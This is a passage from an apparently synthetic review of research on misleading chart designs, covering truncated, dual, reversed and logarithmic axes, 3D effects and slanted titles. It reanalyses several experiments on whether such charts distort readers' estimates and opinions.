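How large a difference looks depends on where the axis starts, so a comparison of charts made by people and by AI would have to record each axis's starting point. If the people started their axes at 25% of the scale and the model started its axes just below the smallest value, readers would probably rate the differences in the model's charts as larger.

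### When starting at zero misleads

Witt argues in *Graph Construction* (2019) that a chart that starts at zero, which this section has so far treated as the honest counterpart, can be as misleading as a truncated one. She relies on a convention in psychology, where researchers compare the difference between two groups with the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By the standard she used, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is big.

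Witt ran five experiments with 9 to 20 students each. The students looked at graphs of made-up memory test scores and judged whether a study method had no effect or a small, medium or big one. The scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, so a small effect was 3 points and a big one was 8. She drew each set of results on three axes: the full range from 0 to 100, the narrowest range that fitted the data, and a range of one to two standard deviations.

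The geometry of her first experiment makes the problem clear. On the narrowest axis, which extended one point beyond the data in each direction, even a small effect took up more than half the chart:

| Axis | Small effect (3 points) | Big effect (8 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full, 0 to 100 | 3% of chart height | 8% |
| Two standard deviations (20 points) | 15% | 40% |
| Narrowest | 60% | 80% |

Every effect looks tiny on the full axis and large on the narrowest one, and students' answers followed this pattern across the five experiments. They judged 86% of effects on the full axis to be small or absent, and they called the effect big on 49% of trials with the narrowest axis. In the first experiment, they underestimated effects by an average of 27% with the full axis and overestimated them by 36% with the narrowest. The average error with the middle range was 1%.

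Witt recommends an axis range of about 1.5 standard deviations. Her experiments support the general idea better than the exact figure, because several ranges between one and two standard deviations worked about equally well. The samples were also small, although each student judged up to 480 graphs.

A more serious problem is that the graphs in her first two experiments did not show how much the scores varied. Without that information, students could not work out whether a 3-point difference was small or big by Witt's standard and had to judge by eye. In effect, she found the axis on which judging by eye gives the conventional answer. Her third experiment partly meets this objection, because she added error bars, which show the uncertainty around each average, and told students how to interpret them. The students still underestimated effects by 28% on the full axis and overestimated them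 by 14% on the narrowest one, compared with 7% on the middle range.

Her advice does not apply to data where the standard deviation has no bearing on what counts as a large difference, but her underlying argument that an axis should make important differences look important still does. Correll and colleagues reach a similar view and reject a sharp division between honest and dishonest charts. They argue that the designer has to decide how severe a change should look, because nothing in a chart's design can settle it.

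Temperature is the clearest case for truncation, because the zero on the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales is arbitrary and the ratio between two temperatures on either scale has no physical meaning. Suppose the values in the opening example were 50°F and 55°F. On a Fahrenheit bar chart that starts at zero, the second bar would be 10% taller. On a Celsius chart that starts at zero, the same temperatures would be 10°C and 12.8°C, and the second bar would be 28% taller. The important measure for the climate is how far temperatures have moved from their usual level, and a small change can have serious consequences. The *National Review* chart hid that change by starting at 0°F.

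Share prices have a meaningful zero, but traders rarely need to see it. On a chart that runs from 0 to 110, a rise from $100 to $102 in a day takes up less than 2% of the chart's height and is barely visible, yet the gain on a large holding may be a lot of money. Correll and colleagues reproduce two more examples that the data visualisation writer Ben Jones collected. Quality control charts compare each measurement with its expected value, and index charts compare each value with its level on a chosen starting date, so the relevant baseline for their readers isn't zero either.

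The shop profits are different because zero means no profit, and a reader may well want to know how many times as much the shop made this year as last. The bars in a truncated chart show the wrong ratio, even if they give a fair impression of whether the change matters to the owner.

### Are line charts exempt?

A blog post from Tableau (2020), the software company where Correll worked, sorts the advice on truncation into four camps. "Anathemists" never allow it. "Line chart exceptionists" forbid it for bars but accept it for lines. "Signalers" allow it if the designer marks the break. "Libertines" base the axis's starting point on the size of the effect. Correll and colleagues designed their experiments mainly to test the signalers' and exceptionists' positions.

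Some experts argue that line charts don't need to start at zero because they represent values differently from bar charts. Alberto Cairo, who wrote *How Charts Lie*, advises a zero baseline when a chart uses height or length, but says the position and angle of a line "don't get distorted" by a higher baseline. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on spotting bad statistics, reason that bars, unlike lines, use an amount of ink to represent a quantity. Tufte makes a narrower exception, for data over time.

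Cairo's claim about angles can't be right as stated, because raising the baseline from 0 to 45 in the opening example steepens the line from 5° to 18°. A better version of the argument is that the heights of bars should have the same ratio as the values, which truncation prevents, whereas a line has no correct slope. Doubling the chart's width also flattens the line, and nobody regards one particular width as correct.

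Other writers doubt that readers treat bar and line charts so differently. Huff's example of a deceptive truncated chart was a line chart of national income. According to Long and Kay, the data journalist Chad Skelton and the visualisation researcher Robert Kosara argue that people judge a point on a line by its distance from the bottom of the chart, just as they judge a bar. Skelton would start most line charts at zero, except when the scale's zero is arbitrary or when a small but important change would otherwise be invisible.

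Correll and colleagues' first experiment partly supports the sceptics. Truncation increased perceived severity in both line charts and bar charts, with no significant difference between them. This is strong evidence that truncating a line chart affects readers, but weaker evidence that truncated line and bar charts are equally misleading, partly because the analysis included only 39 people.

The rating question may also have missed how bar charts differ from line charts. A higher baseline enlarges the gap between two values by the same amount in both, and asking how different the values are may mostly measure that gap. The exceptionists' main complaint is about ratios. Researchers could test it by asking readers of matching bar and line charts how many times as large one value is as the other. If bar-chart readers gave more exaggerated answers, line charts would deserve at least a partial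 exemption.

*Misleading Visualizations in Social and Personality Psychology* (Chiacchia, 2021) found that line graphs were more likely than bar graphs to have a truncated axis, and that their axes were cut further. On average, the truncated axes left out about half of the scale. Chiacchia wants standards that stress showing the full range, but Witt's students judged nearly every effect to be small or absent when graphs did so. Witt is more cautious about truncating bar graphs. She accepts that truncated bars may suggest that one group scored twice as high as another, and her later *Introducing hat graphs* proposes a design without bar lengths, so that the axis can start wherever it makes the effect look the right size.

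Often nobody deliberately chooses a chart's axis range. Witt notes that many statistics and graphing packages set the axis as narrowly as the data allow unless the user changes it. Draco, a system that designs charts automatically, instead requires bar charts to start at zero. An AI model that makes a chart by writing code for one of these tools would get that tool's default unless the model or the user overrode it. The same request could therefore produce a truncated axis with one tool and a full axis with another.

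## Dual axes, reversed axes, uneven scales and 3D effects

A truncated axis makes a difference look bigger but doesn't change its direction. Other misleading designs can make a rise look like a fall, or make one quantity seem to overtake another when the two are in different units. In tests with right and wrong answers, several of these designs cause far more errors than truncation.

### Exaggerating a message or reversing it

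Pandey, Rall and colleagues (2015), in *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, distinguished misleading designs that exaggerate or understate a chart's message from those that reverse it. If town A has slightly cleaner water than town B, an exaggerated chart makes the difference look large, but readers still learn that A's water is cleaner. A reversed chart leads them to believe that B's is. Exaggeration affects answers to "how much" questions, while reversal affects answers to "what" questions, such as what happened to a trend.

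Their online experiment covered four techniques. Three exaggerate: a truncated axis, bubbles that misuse area, and a line chart with a distorted shape. The fourth, an inverted axis, reverses the message. O'Brien (2017) reports in *Interpretations of Data in Ethical vs. Unethical Data Visualizations* that the researchers randomly gave people either a misleading chart or an honest one and compared the two groups' answers. People who saw the misleading charts were more likely to misinterpret the data. According to Si, a student who reviewed the paper for a course, the line chart had the largest effect of the three exaggerating techniques, followed by the truncated axis and then the bubbles.

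That ranking is weak evidence about the techniques themselves. As Correll and colleagues point out, each technique appeared in only one pair of charts, and the experimenters had to decide how far to distort each one. A bar chart with a higher baseline might have ranked above the line chart.

O'Brien repeated the design with 256 people and added a paragraph of accurate text to every chart, since charts in the news rarely appear alone. Half the participants saw honest bar, line and bubble charts, and half saw versions with one deceptive element each. The deceptive versions still changed people's answers. The text may have helped a little, but O'Brien had no group without text, so the experiment didn't measure how much.

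### Reversed axes

On an ordinary vertical axis, larger numbers sit higher on the page. Reversing the axis puts zero at the top, so every upward slope becomes an equally steep downward one. Readers who miss the reversal therefore get the size of a change about right but its direction wrong.

The Florida gun-deaths chart is the standard example of a reversed axis. Bergstrom and Jevin West report in *Calling Bullshit* that most Americans who see it assume the gun lobby was trying to hide the rise in murders. The designer explained, "I prefer to show deaths in negative terms (inverted)." This has some logic, since deaths are a loss, but readers can't tell from the shape of the line that lower means more deaths.

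Reversed axes rarely mislead readers who expect them. For example, a chart of a football team's league position puts first place at the top, and few fans would misread it. Designers can also reverse a horizontal axis, so that values increase from right to left, or a colour scale, so that darker shades stand for smaller numbers.

### Dual axes

A dual-axis chart plots two series in one frame, with one scale on the left and another on the right. The designer chooses both scales, and the data don't determine how they should line up.

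Suppose a town's library visits rise from 50,000 to 80,000 over four years, while the number of boats in its harbour rises from 300 to 330. The left axis shows visits and always runs from 40,000 to 90,000. The right axis shows boats, and the table gives each point's height as a share of the chart's height for three choices of that axis's range.

| Year | Visits | Boats | Height of visits | Boats on 290–340 | Boats on 200–400 | Boats on 0–400 |
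|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 300 | 20% | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 60,000 | 310 | 40% | 40% | 55% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 70,000 | 320 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 330 | 80% | 80% | 65% | 82.5% |

With the first right axis, the two lines coincide. With the second, the visits line starts well below the boats line, meets it in year 3 and finishes above it. With the third, the lines never touch.

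A designer can do this to any two series that both rise. To put the first and last values of a series at heights *p* and *q*, the axis needs

range = (last − first) ÷ (*q* − *p*)

bottom = first − *p* × range

For the boats, the range is (330 − 300) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2), or 50, and the bottom is 300 − 0.2 × 50, or 290. These values guarantee a match only at the two ends. The middle points also match if the series have similar shapes, as many do over a few years.

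The coinciding lines hide that visits grew by 60% and boats by only 10%. The crossing is also meaningless, because it shows only that 70,000 visits on one scale happen to be at the same height as 320 boats on the other. A chart where both series have the same unit is probably the most misleading, because readers then have good reason to believe that one has overtaken the other.

Matching lines on a dual-axis chart may also suggest that one thing causes the other. *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data* (2019) found that people read less causation into bar charts than into charts with lines or dots, possibly because lines suggest a continuous trend. The experiments did not test dual axes, so applying the finding to them is a guess.

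Some dual axes are harmless. If the left axis shows temperatures in Celsius and the right one shows the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, the conversion determines the second scale, so the designer can't adjust it to mislead. For unrelated series, an honest alternative is to set both to 100 in the first year and plot them on a single axis. Visits that rose by 60% would then end at 160, and boats that rose by 10% would end at 110.

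### Uneven time intervals

The slope of a line depends on the horizontal distance between its points as well as the change in value. Suppose a village grows by exactly 100 people every year, and a designer spaces the marks for 2000, 2010, 2015 and 2016 equally. The line rises by 1,000 people, then 500, then 100 over equal distances, so steady growth appears to slow. If the longer gaps between years came last, the same growth would appear to speed up.

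Uneven intervals on a time axis are hard to spot because the years are still in the right order. Readers can find the problem only by subtracting one label from the next.

An uneven scale is also easy to create by accident. Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) note in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* that the default settings of Matplotlib, a popular plotting library, avoid reversed axes and inconsistent spacing. But if the code supplies years as text rather than numbers, Matplotlib treats them as labels and spaces them evenly, whatever the gaps between them. Both people and AI models can make this mistake when writing plotting code.

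### Logarithmic scales

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios instead of equal differences, so the distance from 100 to 200 is the same as the distance from 400 to 800. The table shows a quantity that doubles each year.

| Value | Height on an ordinary axis (0 to 1,000) | Height on a log axis (100 to 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0% |
| 200 | 20% | 30% |
| 400 | 40% | 60% |
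| 800 | 80% | 90% |

Doubling becomes a straight line on the log axis, which suits readers who want to know whether the growth rate is changing. It misleads readers who want to compare amounts, because the last step adds 400 but looks no bigger than the first, which adds 100. A reader who assumes an ordinary scale would also misjudge values between the labels, putting the point halfway up this axis at 550 when it is about 316.

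### Area and 3D effects

Scaling a bubble's diameter to the data exaggerates differences, just as scaling an icon in both height and width does. Scaling the bubble's area instead makes its size proportional to the data, although people still underestimate differences between areas.

A 3D pie chart tilts the circle away from the viewer, which flattens it into an ellipse and changes the angles. If the tilt halves the pie's height on the page, a quarter slice at the front spans about 127° and a quarter slice at the side spans about 53°. Without perspective, the two slices still have equal areas, so readers who compared only areas would not be misled. But the pie's visible front edge adds colour to the slices nearest the viewer. A designer can make a slice look more important by turning the pie until that slice is at the front.

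The top of a 3D bar has a front edge and a back edge, which sit at different heights on the page. Readers who trace across to a gridline get a different value depending on which edge they follow.

### Aspect ratio and compressed axes

Changing a chart's proportions alters every slope but leaves the numbers and labels the same. A line that climbs a third of the chart's height from one side to the other rises at 18° in a square chart, 45° in a chart three times as tall as it is wide, and about 6° in one three times as wide as it is tall. Pandey and colleagues' line chart used this technique. No single shape is correct, so an experimenter who needs a non-misleading version for comparison can at best choose a conventional shape.

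A compressed axis runs far beyond the largest value, which hides differences that a truncated axis would exaggerate. On an axis from 0 to 1,000, the gap between 50 and 55 takes up half a percent of the chart's height.

### How the techniques rank

The broadest comparison comes from Rho and colleagues, who tested matched pairs of charts. Before the analysis, they dropped 10 of their 78 students for getting more than two of six very easy check questions wrong. The multiple-choice questions included one wrong answer that matched the chart's misleading feature.

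The published ratios in this table compare the honest chart with the misleading one, in that order, so a higher ratio means a more deceptive design. The last column gives an odds ratio recalculated from the average accuracies, in the same order.

| Misleader | Honest chart, % correct | Misleading chart, % correct | Accuracy drop (points) | Published ratio | Recalculated odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
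| Uneven time axis (line) | 95.2 | 8.0 | 87.2 | 15.4 | 228 |
| Reversed vertical axis (line) | 97.0 | 16.5 | 80.5 | 7.1 | 164 |
| Reversed horizontal axis (scatterplot) | 97.7 | 26.8 | 70.9 | 4.1 | 116 |
| Dual axes (line) | 80.8 | 16.1 | 64.7 | 6.3 | 22 |
| Logarithmic axis (scatterplot) | 98.1 | 36.7 | 61.4 | 2.9 | 89 |
| 3D pie | 74.6 | 21.3 | 53.3 | 4.2 | 11 |
| 3D pie with a slice pulled out | 70.2 | 21.3 | 48.9 | 4.0 | 8.7 |
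| 3D bars | 89.9 | 52.2 | 37.7 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Truncated axis (line) | 87.8 | 59.1 | 28.7 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Truncated axis (bar) | 86.7 | 61.0 | 25.7 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Reversed colour scale (map) | 97.7 | 84.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| Icons instead of bars | 95.5 | 91.5 | 4.0 | No clear effect | 2.0 |
| Compressed axis (bar) | 90.4 | 92.2 | −1.8 | No clear effect | 0.8 |
| Compressed axis (line) | 90.4 | 92.6 | −2.2 | No clear effect | 0.8 |

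Most of the published odds ratios, including the overall figure of 1.85, are closer to ratios of accuracies than to true odds ratios, which is why the last two columns differ so much. The recalculated figures are rough because they ignore differences between students and between questions, but those differences are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

The mix-up affects the conclusions because Rho and colleagues sorted the misleaders with cut-offs meant for true odds ratios, where anything above 6.71 counts as large. They therefore describe the effect of truncation as negligible and the effect of logarithmic axes as small, even though accuracy fell by 61 points with logarithmic axes. With the recalculated figures, logarithmic axes have a large effect and truncation a medium one.

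Three of the designs must have drawn students towards particular wrong answers rather than just confusing them, because students scored lower than they would have by guessing. The multiple-choice questions had three to six options, so guessing would have given at least 17% correct. Students scored 8% with uneven time axes and about 16% with reversed vertical axes and with dual axes.

### Why some misleaders fool more people

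Rho and colleagues suggest that readers rely on values increasing from bottom to top and from left to right, and that a chart becomes far more deceptive when it breaks this pattern. The results for reversed axes fit this explanation, but some others in the table don't. Dual and logarithmic axes usually keep values in the normal order, yet accuracy still fell by more than 60 points. A reversed colour scale breaks the expected order, but most students read the map correctly.

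A better explanation may be that a misleader works when the picture suggests an obvious but wrong answer to the question. The slope of a line seems to show whether deaths rose or fell, so readers have no reason to check the axis. But a map's shades mean little without the legend, so anyone trying to answer a question about the numbers has to read the legend, which reveals the trick. This would also fit the finding by Kim and colleagues that reversing a map's legend did little harm until readers were distracted.

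On this account, the ranking depends on the questions as well as the misleaders. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that their question types differed between graphs. For pie charts, students had to put every slice in the right order, so swapping two similar slices made the whole answer wrong. This makes the pie chart results hard to compare with the others in the table.

### Scoring, speed and practice

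Generous marking of the students' typed estimates for the truncated charts raises another doubt. One pair of charts shows 250 dogs adopted in 2018 and 300 in 2019, so if the dogs adopted in 2018 eat 1 million bags of food, those adopted in 2019 eat 1.2 million. The truncated version starts at 240, which makes the second bar six times as tall as the first and suggests an answer of 6 million. With the cutoff at the geometric mean of 1.2 million and 6 million, any overestimate up to about 2.7 million, more than double the true answer, would count as right.

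*CHARTOM* (Bharti, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, can be used to check whether this hid a large effect. It evidently uses the same students' answers, since its error rates for the multiple-choice questions match those of the earlier paper, but it counts typed estimates as correct only if they are within 10% of the true value.

| Truncated chart | Accuracy drop, generous marking | Accuracy drop, within 10% |
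|---|---|---|
| Line | 29 points | 17 points |
| Bar | 26 points | 22 points |

Stricter marking made the drops in accuracy smaller, mainly because students got so many more answers wrong on the honest charts. On the honest versions of the truncated line charts, the share of wrong answers rose from 12% to 51%. Generous marking therefore did not hide a large drop in accuracy, but it may have hidden how far the estimates moved, which neither method records. Measuring whether people overestimated, and by how much, would be more informative than either pass mark.

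Bharti and colleagues call the share of wrong answers on each chart its Human Misleadingness Index and treat it as the fraction of people the chart misleads. By that measure, the undistorted versions of the compressed charts mislead 76% of people, which can't be right. Most of those students were just imprecise. Bharti and colleagues also go too far in saying that truncated bar charts do not mislead people, because 53% of answers were wrong with truncation and 31% without it.

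Its own ranking by odds and the recalculated odds ratios both still put uneven time axes and reversed axes at the top, but they move logarithmic axes above dual axes and 3D pies. The order in the middle therefore depends on the measure used.

Students had no time limit, but an instructional video told them to extract information quickly, as they would while scrolling through social media. They averaged about 13 seconds per chart. More time would probably help most with a reversed axis, because a reader can spot the reversal with one look at the labels. In CALVI, where people took longer, reversed axes were not among the three hardest misleaders, although its questions were different.

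Practice, by contrast, can make readers more accurate. In *Perceptually Training Viewers against Misleading Data Visualizations with Informative Feedback*, by Rho, Rau and colleagues, one group worked through 45 misleading charts with reversed axes, truncated axes or 3D pies. They received no feedback, but their accuracy on those designs rose from 51% to 71%. Practice on those three designs did not help with dual axes or uneven time axes, even for groups that got feedback. The students in the ranking experiment saw four misleading charts of each kind, so some may have learned along the way, and the first misleading chart may be more deceptive than the average suggests.

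That training study also describes truncated bar charts as highly deceptive and cites the ranking experiment as support, but the ranking experiment had called their effect negligible.

### How little is known about dual axes

Evidence on dual axes is limited. Pandey and colleagues did not test them, and CALVI has no items about them. The 65-point drop comes from four pairs of charts and 68 students at one university. The training study tested dual-axis charts but combined their scores with those of four other designs. These two experiments, from a single research group, appear to be the only direct tests since 2015 of whether dual axes mislead people.

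Dual axes merit more research because they are both common and deceptive. Suppose one person answered one question about each of the 171 truncated axes, 78 dual axes and 19 reversed axes that Lo and colleagues tagged, and accuracy fell by as much as it did in the ranking experiment. Dual axes would cause about 50 extra wrong answers, truncated axes about 44 and reversed axes about 15. This calculation is crude, since the collection contains only faults that somebody noticed, but it suggests that reversed axes get more attention than their share of the harm justifies.

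Researchers can't assume that a chart-reading model will identify the charts that people misread. Tonglet and colleagues found that 18 older multimodal models, which take images as well as text, averaged 35% correct on dual-axis charts, compared with 16% for the students.

### Harmless by one measure, misleading by another

Truncation reliably makes differences look bigger, but it ranks near the bottom because readers can still get the numbers from the labels. Pandey and colleagues account for this by separating deception at the level of the chart from deception at the level of the message, which an accuracy test can miss.

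Aspect ratio is the clearest example of a distortion that an accuracy test could easily miss. Stretching a line chart leaves every label correct and every value in order, so readers can find the same answer to a question about the data in the same way. Yet the stretched line chart produced the largest of the three exaggerations that Pandey and colleagues tested.

Compressed axes did not reduce accuracy in the ranking experiment, but the students in Witt's study tended to underestimate effects when the axis showed the full range of scores. Readers of a side-effects chart with such an axis might read every number correctly and still dismiss a serious risk.

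A reversed axis probably leads readers to mistake a rise for a fall, or a fall for a rise. It leaves the line equally steep, so there is little reason to expect them to misjudge the size of the change. An experiment that asked only about severity could therefore miss the worst misreading in the chart. Comparing human-made and AI-made charts takes at least two questions per chart, one about what happened and one about how much it seems to matter.

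## Whether a misleading chart changes opinions

A misleading chart can make a reader misread a value, see a difference as larger than it is, or change an opinion or decision. Most of the experiments described so far measured one of the first two effects, but people worry about misleading charts mainly because of the third.

A chart can mislead readers without changing their opinions. Suppose road accidents in a town rise from 50 to 55 a year, and a campaign for speed cameras publishes the figures on a chart with a truncated axis. One resident might read both numbers correctly, feel that the roads have become much more dangerous, and still oppose the cameras because she thinks the council only wants the fines. Another might wrongly believe that accidents have doubled, but he already supported the cameras before he saw the chart.

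### A fictional bird in Denmark

Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading graphs in context*, measured both estimates and opinions. They invented the Bluebeak, a non-native bird living in Denmark, so that nobody would already have a strong view on the subject. Their analysis covered 247 US adults. Each read one of two stories, which presented the bird either as endangered or as harmful to the Danish ecosystem, and saw one of two line charts of its rising numbers. The normal chart's vertical axis started at zero, while the truncated chart's started two standard deviations below the average value. Participants then rated the situation from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) and estimated the percentage increase in the number of birds.

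| Story | Chart | People | Average rating | Average estimate of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endangered | Normal | 71 | 4.07 | 17% |
| Endangered | Truncated | 60 | 4.28 | 28% |
| Harmful | Normal | 63 | 2.21 | 22% |
| Harmful | Truncated | 53 | 2.43 | 29% |

After adjusting for age, education and gender, the researchers found that the choice of story moved ratings by 1.86 points. Truncation moved them by 0.25 points and raised estimates of the increase by 9.1 percentage points.

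People who saw the truncated chart estimated the increase at about 29% on average. The paper gives the true increase as about 16% in one place and 19.4% in another, so the average estimate was too high by roughly half or more. Truncation affected numerical estimates more clearly here than in the context-free experiments, perhaps because these participants had no practice and weren't asked to read off the values first.

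The real effect on estimates may be even larger. Driessen and colleagues removed 41 people for extreme answers. If truncation produced more of the extreme overestimates, removing those people would hide part of its effect. After all exclusions, 113 people remained in the truncated groups and 134 in the normal ones, though that gap could easily arise by chance. Some of the extreme answers had another cause, such as one person's estimate of a 3,000% increase, possibly given because 3,000 was the highest number on the axis.

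### Does the effect vanish?

Despite these results, Driessen and colleagues report in their abstract that the misleading chart had no effect on opinions and no significant effect on estimates. They base this on a second statistical model, which includes each person's score on a four-question test of graph literacy. Neither effect of truncation is significant in that model, and they conclude that the effects disappear after accounting for graph literacy.

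This conclusion misinterprets the model. As well as the literacy score, the model includes an interaction, a term that allows truncation to affect people with different scores differently. The effect for a given person is then

effect of truncation = chart coefficient + interaction coefficient × literacy score

The chart coefficient on its own is therefore the effect on someone who got every literacy question wrong. Few participants can have scored zero, because the average was about 1.7 and most scores were close to it. The estimate relies on extrapolation, so it is very uncertain.

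| Model | Effect on rating (95% interval) | Effect on estimate, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Without literacy | 0.25 (0.03 to 0.46) | 9.1 (5.9 to 12.4) |
| With literacy, for a score of 0 | 0.38 (−0.43 to 1.19) | 5.7 (−6.9 to 18.2) |
| With literacy, for a score of 1.7 | 0.26 | 9.0 |

The last row is not in the paper but is calculated from its published coefficients: 0.38 − 0.07 × 1.7 = 0.26 for ratings, and 5.68 + 1.96 × 1.7 = 9.0 for estimates. For a participant with average literacy, both effects are almost the same as in the first model.

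Driessen and colleagues also conclude that truncation mainly distorted the estimates of people with low graph literacy. If anything, their coefficients imply a larger effect on people with higher literacy, by about 2 percentage points for each extra correct answer on the literacy test. But the 95% interval for that figure runs from about −5 to 9, so the experiment can't show who is more vulnerable.

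### Bigger estimates, same opinions

A better reason to doubt that truncation changed opinions is that ratings rose by about 0.2 points in both the endangered-bird group and the harmful-bird group. If the truncated chart had influenced people by exaggerating the growth, ratings should have risen in the first group and fallen in the second, because a steeper line should be better news about an endangered bird and worse news about a harmful one.

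The average shift in the expected direction is half the difference between the two changes, (0.21 − 0.22) ÷ 2, which is almost exactly zero. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 points either way. So truncation substantially changed how much growth people thought had happened, but there is no sign that it moved their opinions in the direction an exaggerated trend should. The small rise in both groups may be due to chance or to people liking lines that go up.

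The story had a far larger effect, but that effect doesn't measure deception. People read in the stories whether more Bluebeaks would be a good thing, and anyone who believed them had good reason to rate the same trend differently. To test whether the words around a chart can mislead, a study would need text that gives a one-sided account of the same facts.

### Slanted titles

Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018), in *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, ran such a test with two charts that each supported both sides of a political argument. One showed that the United States had accepted more Syrian refugees than most of the other countries on the chart, but the fewest as a share of its population. The other showed that the US military budget had risen over the decades in constant dollars but fallen as a share of the economy. Each title was accurate but described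 only one of the two facts its chart showed.

The 104 US adults in the experiment saw both charts, each with a title that either supported or opposed a policy, such as admitting more refugees. They had to look at each chart for at least 30 seconds and answer three factual questions about it. Later, when they could no longer see the charts, they wrote down the main message of each.

| Title | Message supported the policy | Message opposed it | Neutral message |
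|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 46% | 12% | 42% |
| Opposing | 13% | 29% | 58% |

Of the 101 recalled messages that took a side, 77 took the same side as the title. The table gives a better idea of the title's influence because it also includes people who recalled a neutral message. Replacing an opposing title with a supporting one raised the share of supportive messages by 33 percentage points. The experiment had no group with a neutral title, so it can't show how much each slanted title on its own changed what people remembered.

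Many people took in the title's message without noticing. A third of participants said they couldn't remember either title, although many of them had already written down a title's content as the chart's main message. At least 80% rated the information as neutral, often saying that statistics can't be biased.

Opinions moved much less. Participants rated their support for each policy on a seven-point scale before and after seeing the chart, and Kong and colleagues found no significant effect of the title. Their published counts don't rule out an effect, however. On refugees, average support rose by 0.57 points among people who saw the supporting title and by 0.04 among those who saw the opposing one. On the military budget, the difference between the two groups was 0.13 points in the opposite direction. The refugee result would be significant on its own, but it's unfair to single out the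 stronger of two results after seeing both. An experiment of this size could also easily miss a small effect.

*Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment* (Kong, Liu and Karahalios, 2019) reports a follow-up with 200 people in which the mismatch between chart and title was more obvious. Half the participants saw charts that showed the data that the chart's title described in faint grey and the opposing data in a dark colour. The other half saw charts that left out the data that the title described.

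| Chart | Recalled message matched title | Recalled message matched the chart's emphasis | Recalled only the general topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title's data in grey | 34% | 14% | 53% |
| Title's data missing | 32% | 21% | 47% |

Even when the chart left out the data behind its title, 60% of responses described the title as appropriate. Depending on the chart and the condition, 72% to 87% of people called the information neutral. The titles were still true, so readers who found them appropriate had accepted a claim without evidence from the chart, but not a false claim.

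A title can be slanted even when its writer doesn't intend to deceive. In their 2018 study, Kong and colleagues also asked people to write titles for the two charts, and 62 of the 213 titles that were supposed to be neutral took a side. The researchers suspect that the writers' own views influenced the titles. The evidence for this is weak, because 26 of the slanted titles agreed with the writer's opinion and 18 went against it, a split that chance could easily produce.

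Lauer and O'Brien's *How People Are Influenced by Deceptive Tactics in Everyday Charts and Graphs* (2020) covers both deceptive designs and exaggerated titles. Lauer and Sanchez's *What Eye Tracking Can Show Us About How People Are Influenced* (2023) extends that work by tracking the eyes of 57 people, and cites earlier research suggesting that both kinds of deception work. But this research, like O'Brien's earlier experiment on charts with accurate text, mainly examines how people interpret a chart, so it leaves open whether the chart changes their opinions.

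### Can any chart change people's minds?

If honest charts rarely change opinions, it would be unsurprising that misleading ones don't. Pandey and colleagues tested in 2014 whether charts persuade people more than tables of the same numbers. *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization*, a student presentation about their paper (Fratamico, 2014), describes an online experiment with 720 US residents on video games, corporate tax and prison. Participants rated how far they agreed with a statement, such as that violent video games do not contribute to youth violence. They then saw evidence for it in charts or tables and rated the statement again.

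Among people without a strong view, charts were about 8% more persuasive than tables. 7wData's *The Persuasiveness of a Chart Depends on the Reader* adds that charts worked less well on people who strongly disagreed with the message. Those who did not change their minds gave reasons including distrust of the data and attachment to their core beliefs.

Some of the experiment's exhibits were reasoning misleaders, although it wasn't designed to test misleading charts. One exhibit showed that video game sales quadrupled between 1995 and 2008 while juvenile crime fell. Another showed that Japan had higher game sales per person than the United States and fewer juvenile murders. Neither comparison shows that violent games are harmless, because many other things affect crime. The experiment therefore suggests that a weak argument can be slightly more persuasive with a chart than with a table.

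Other results on persuasion are mixed. Kong and colleagues cite an experiment by Tal and Wansink in which adding a trivial graph made an advertisement more persuasive. Dragicevic and Jansen repeated the experiment four times and found no effect on persuasion.

Charts may be better at changing beliefs about facts than at changing opinions. The World Economic Forum's *Charts change hearts and minds better than words do* (2018) describes survey experiments by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler in which graphs reduced false factual beliefs more than the same information in text did. This finding is narrower than the headline suggests, because someone can accept that the climate is warming and still oppose a carbon tax. It fits the Bluebeak results, where people's estimates changed but their opinions apparently did not. If misleading charts work similarly, their main harm may be to leave people with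 false beliefs about facts.

Misleading charts can still affect opinions and decisions. Driessen and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which badly designed bar charts influenced decisions, and a 2012 experiment in which distorted graphs affected people's judgements as well as their comprehension. They suggest that their own result may differ from the 2012 result because they used line charts instead of bar charts.

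### How people argued with charts during the pandemic

Lisnic and colleagues studied what kinds of misleading chart people see outside experiments, using a sample of 9,958 posts from 2.2 billion tweets about Covid sent between May 2020 and September 2021. About 12% of the charts broke a common design rule. Dual axes appeared in 5.4% of posts, values shown as areas or volumes in 5.0%, truncated axes in 1.2% and reversed axes in 0.6%.

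Most of the posts only reported numbers. The other 1,539 used a chart to argue for or against measures such as masks and vaccines, or to promote alternative treatments such as ivermectin. The table shows the share of posts in each group that had each fault.

| Fault | Supported measures (517 posts) | Opposed measures (954) | Promoted alternatives (68) | Neutral (8,419) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any design violation | 10% | 14% | 10% | 12% |
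| Any reasoning error | 62% | 95% | 97% | Not applicable |
| Cherry-picked data | 28% | 40% | 75% | Not applicable |
| Unjustified causal claim | 42% | 44% | 85% | Not applicable |
| Arbitrary threshold | 2% | 47% | 0% | Not applicable |
| Misread chart | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0% | Not applicable |

Design violations were about as common in neutral posts as in argumentative ones. Combining the published figures suggests that roughly 1,150 argumentative posts, or three-quarters of them, paired a reasoning error with a chart that broke no common design rule.

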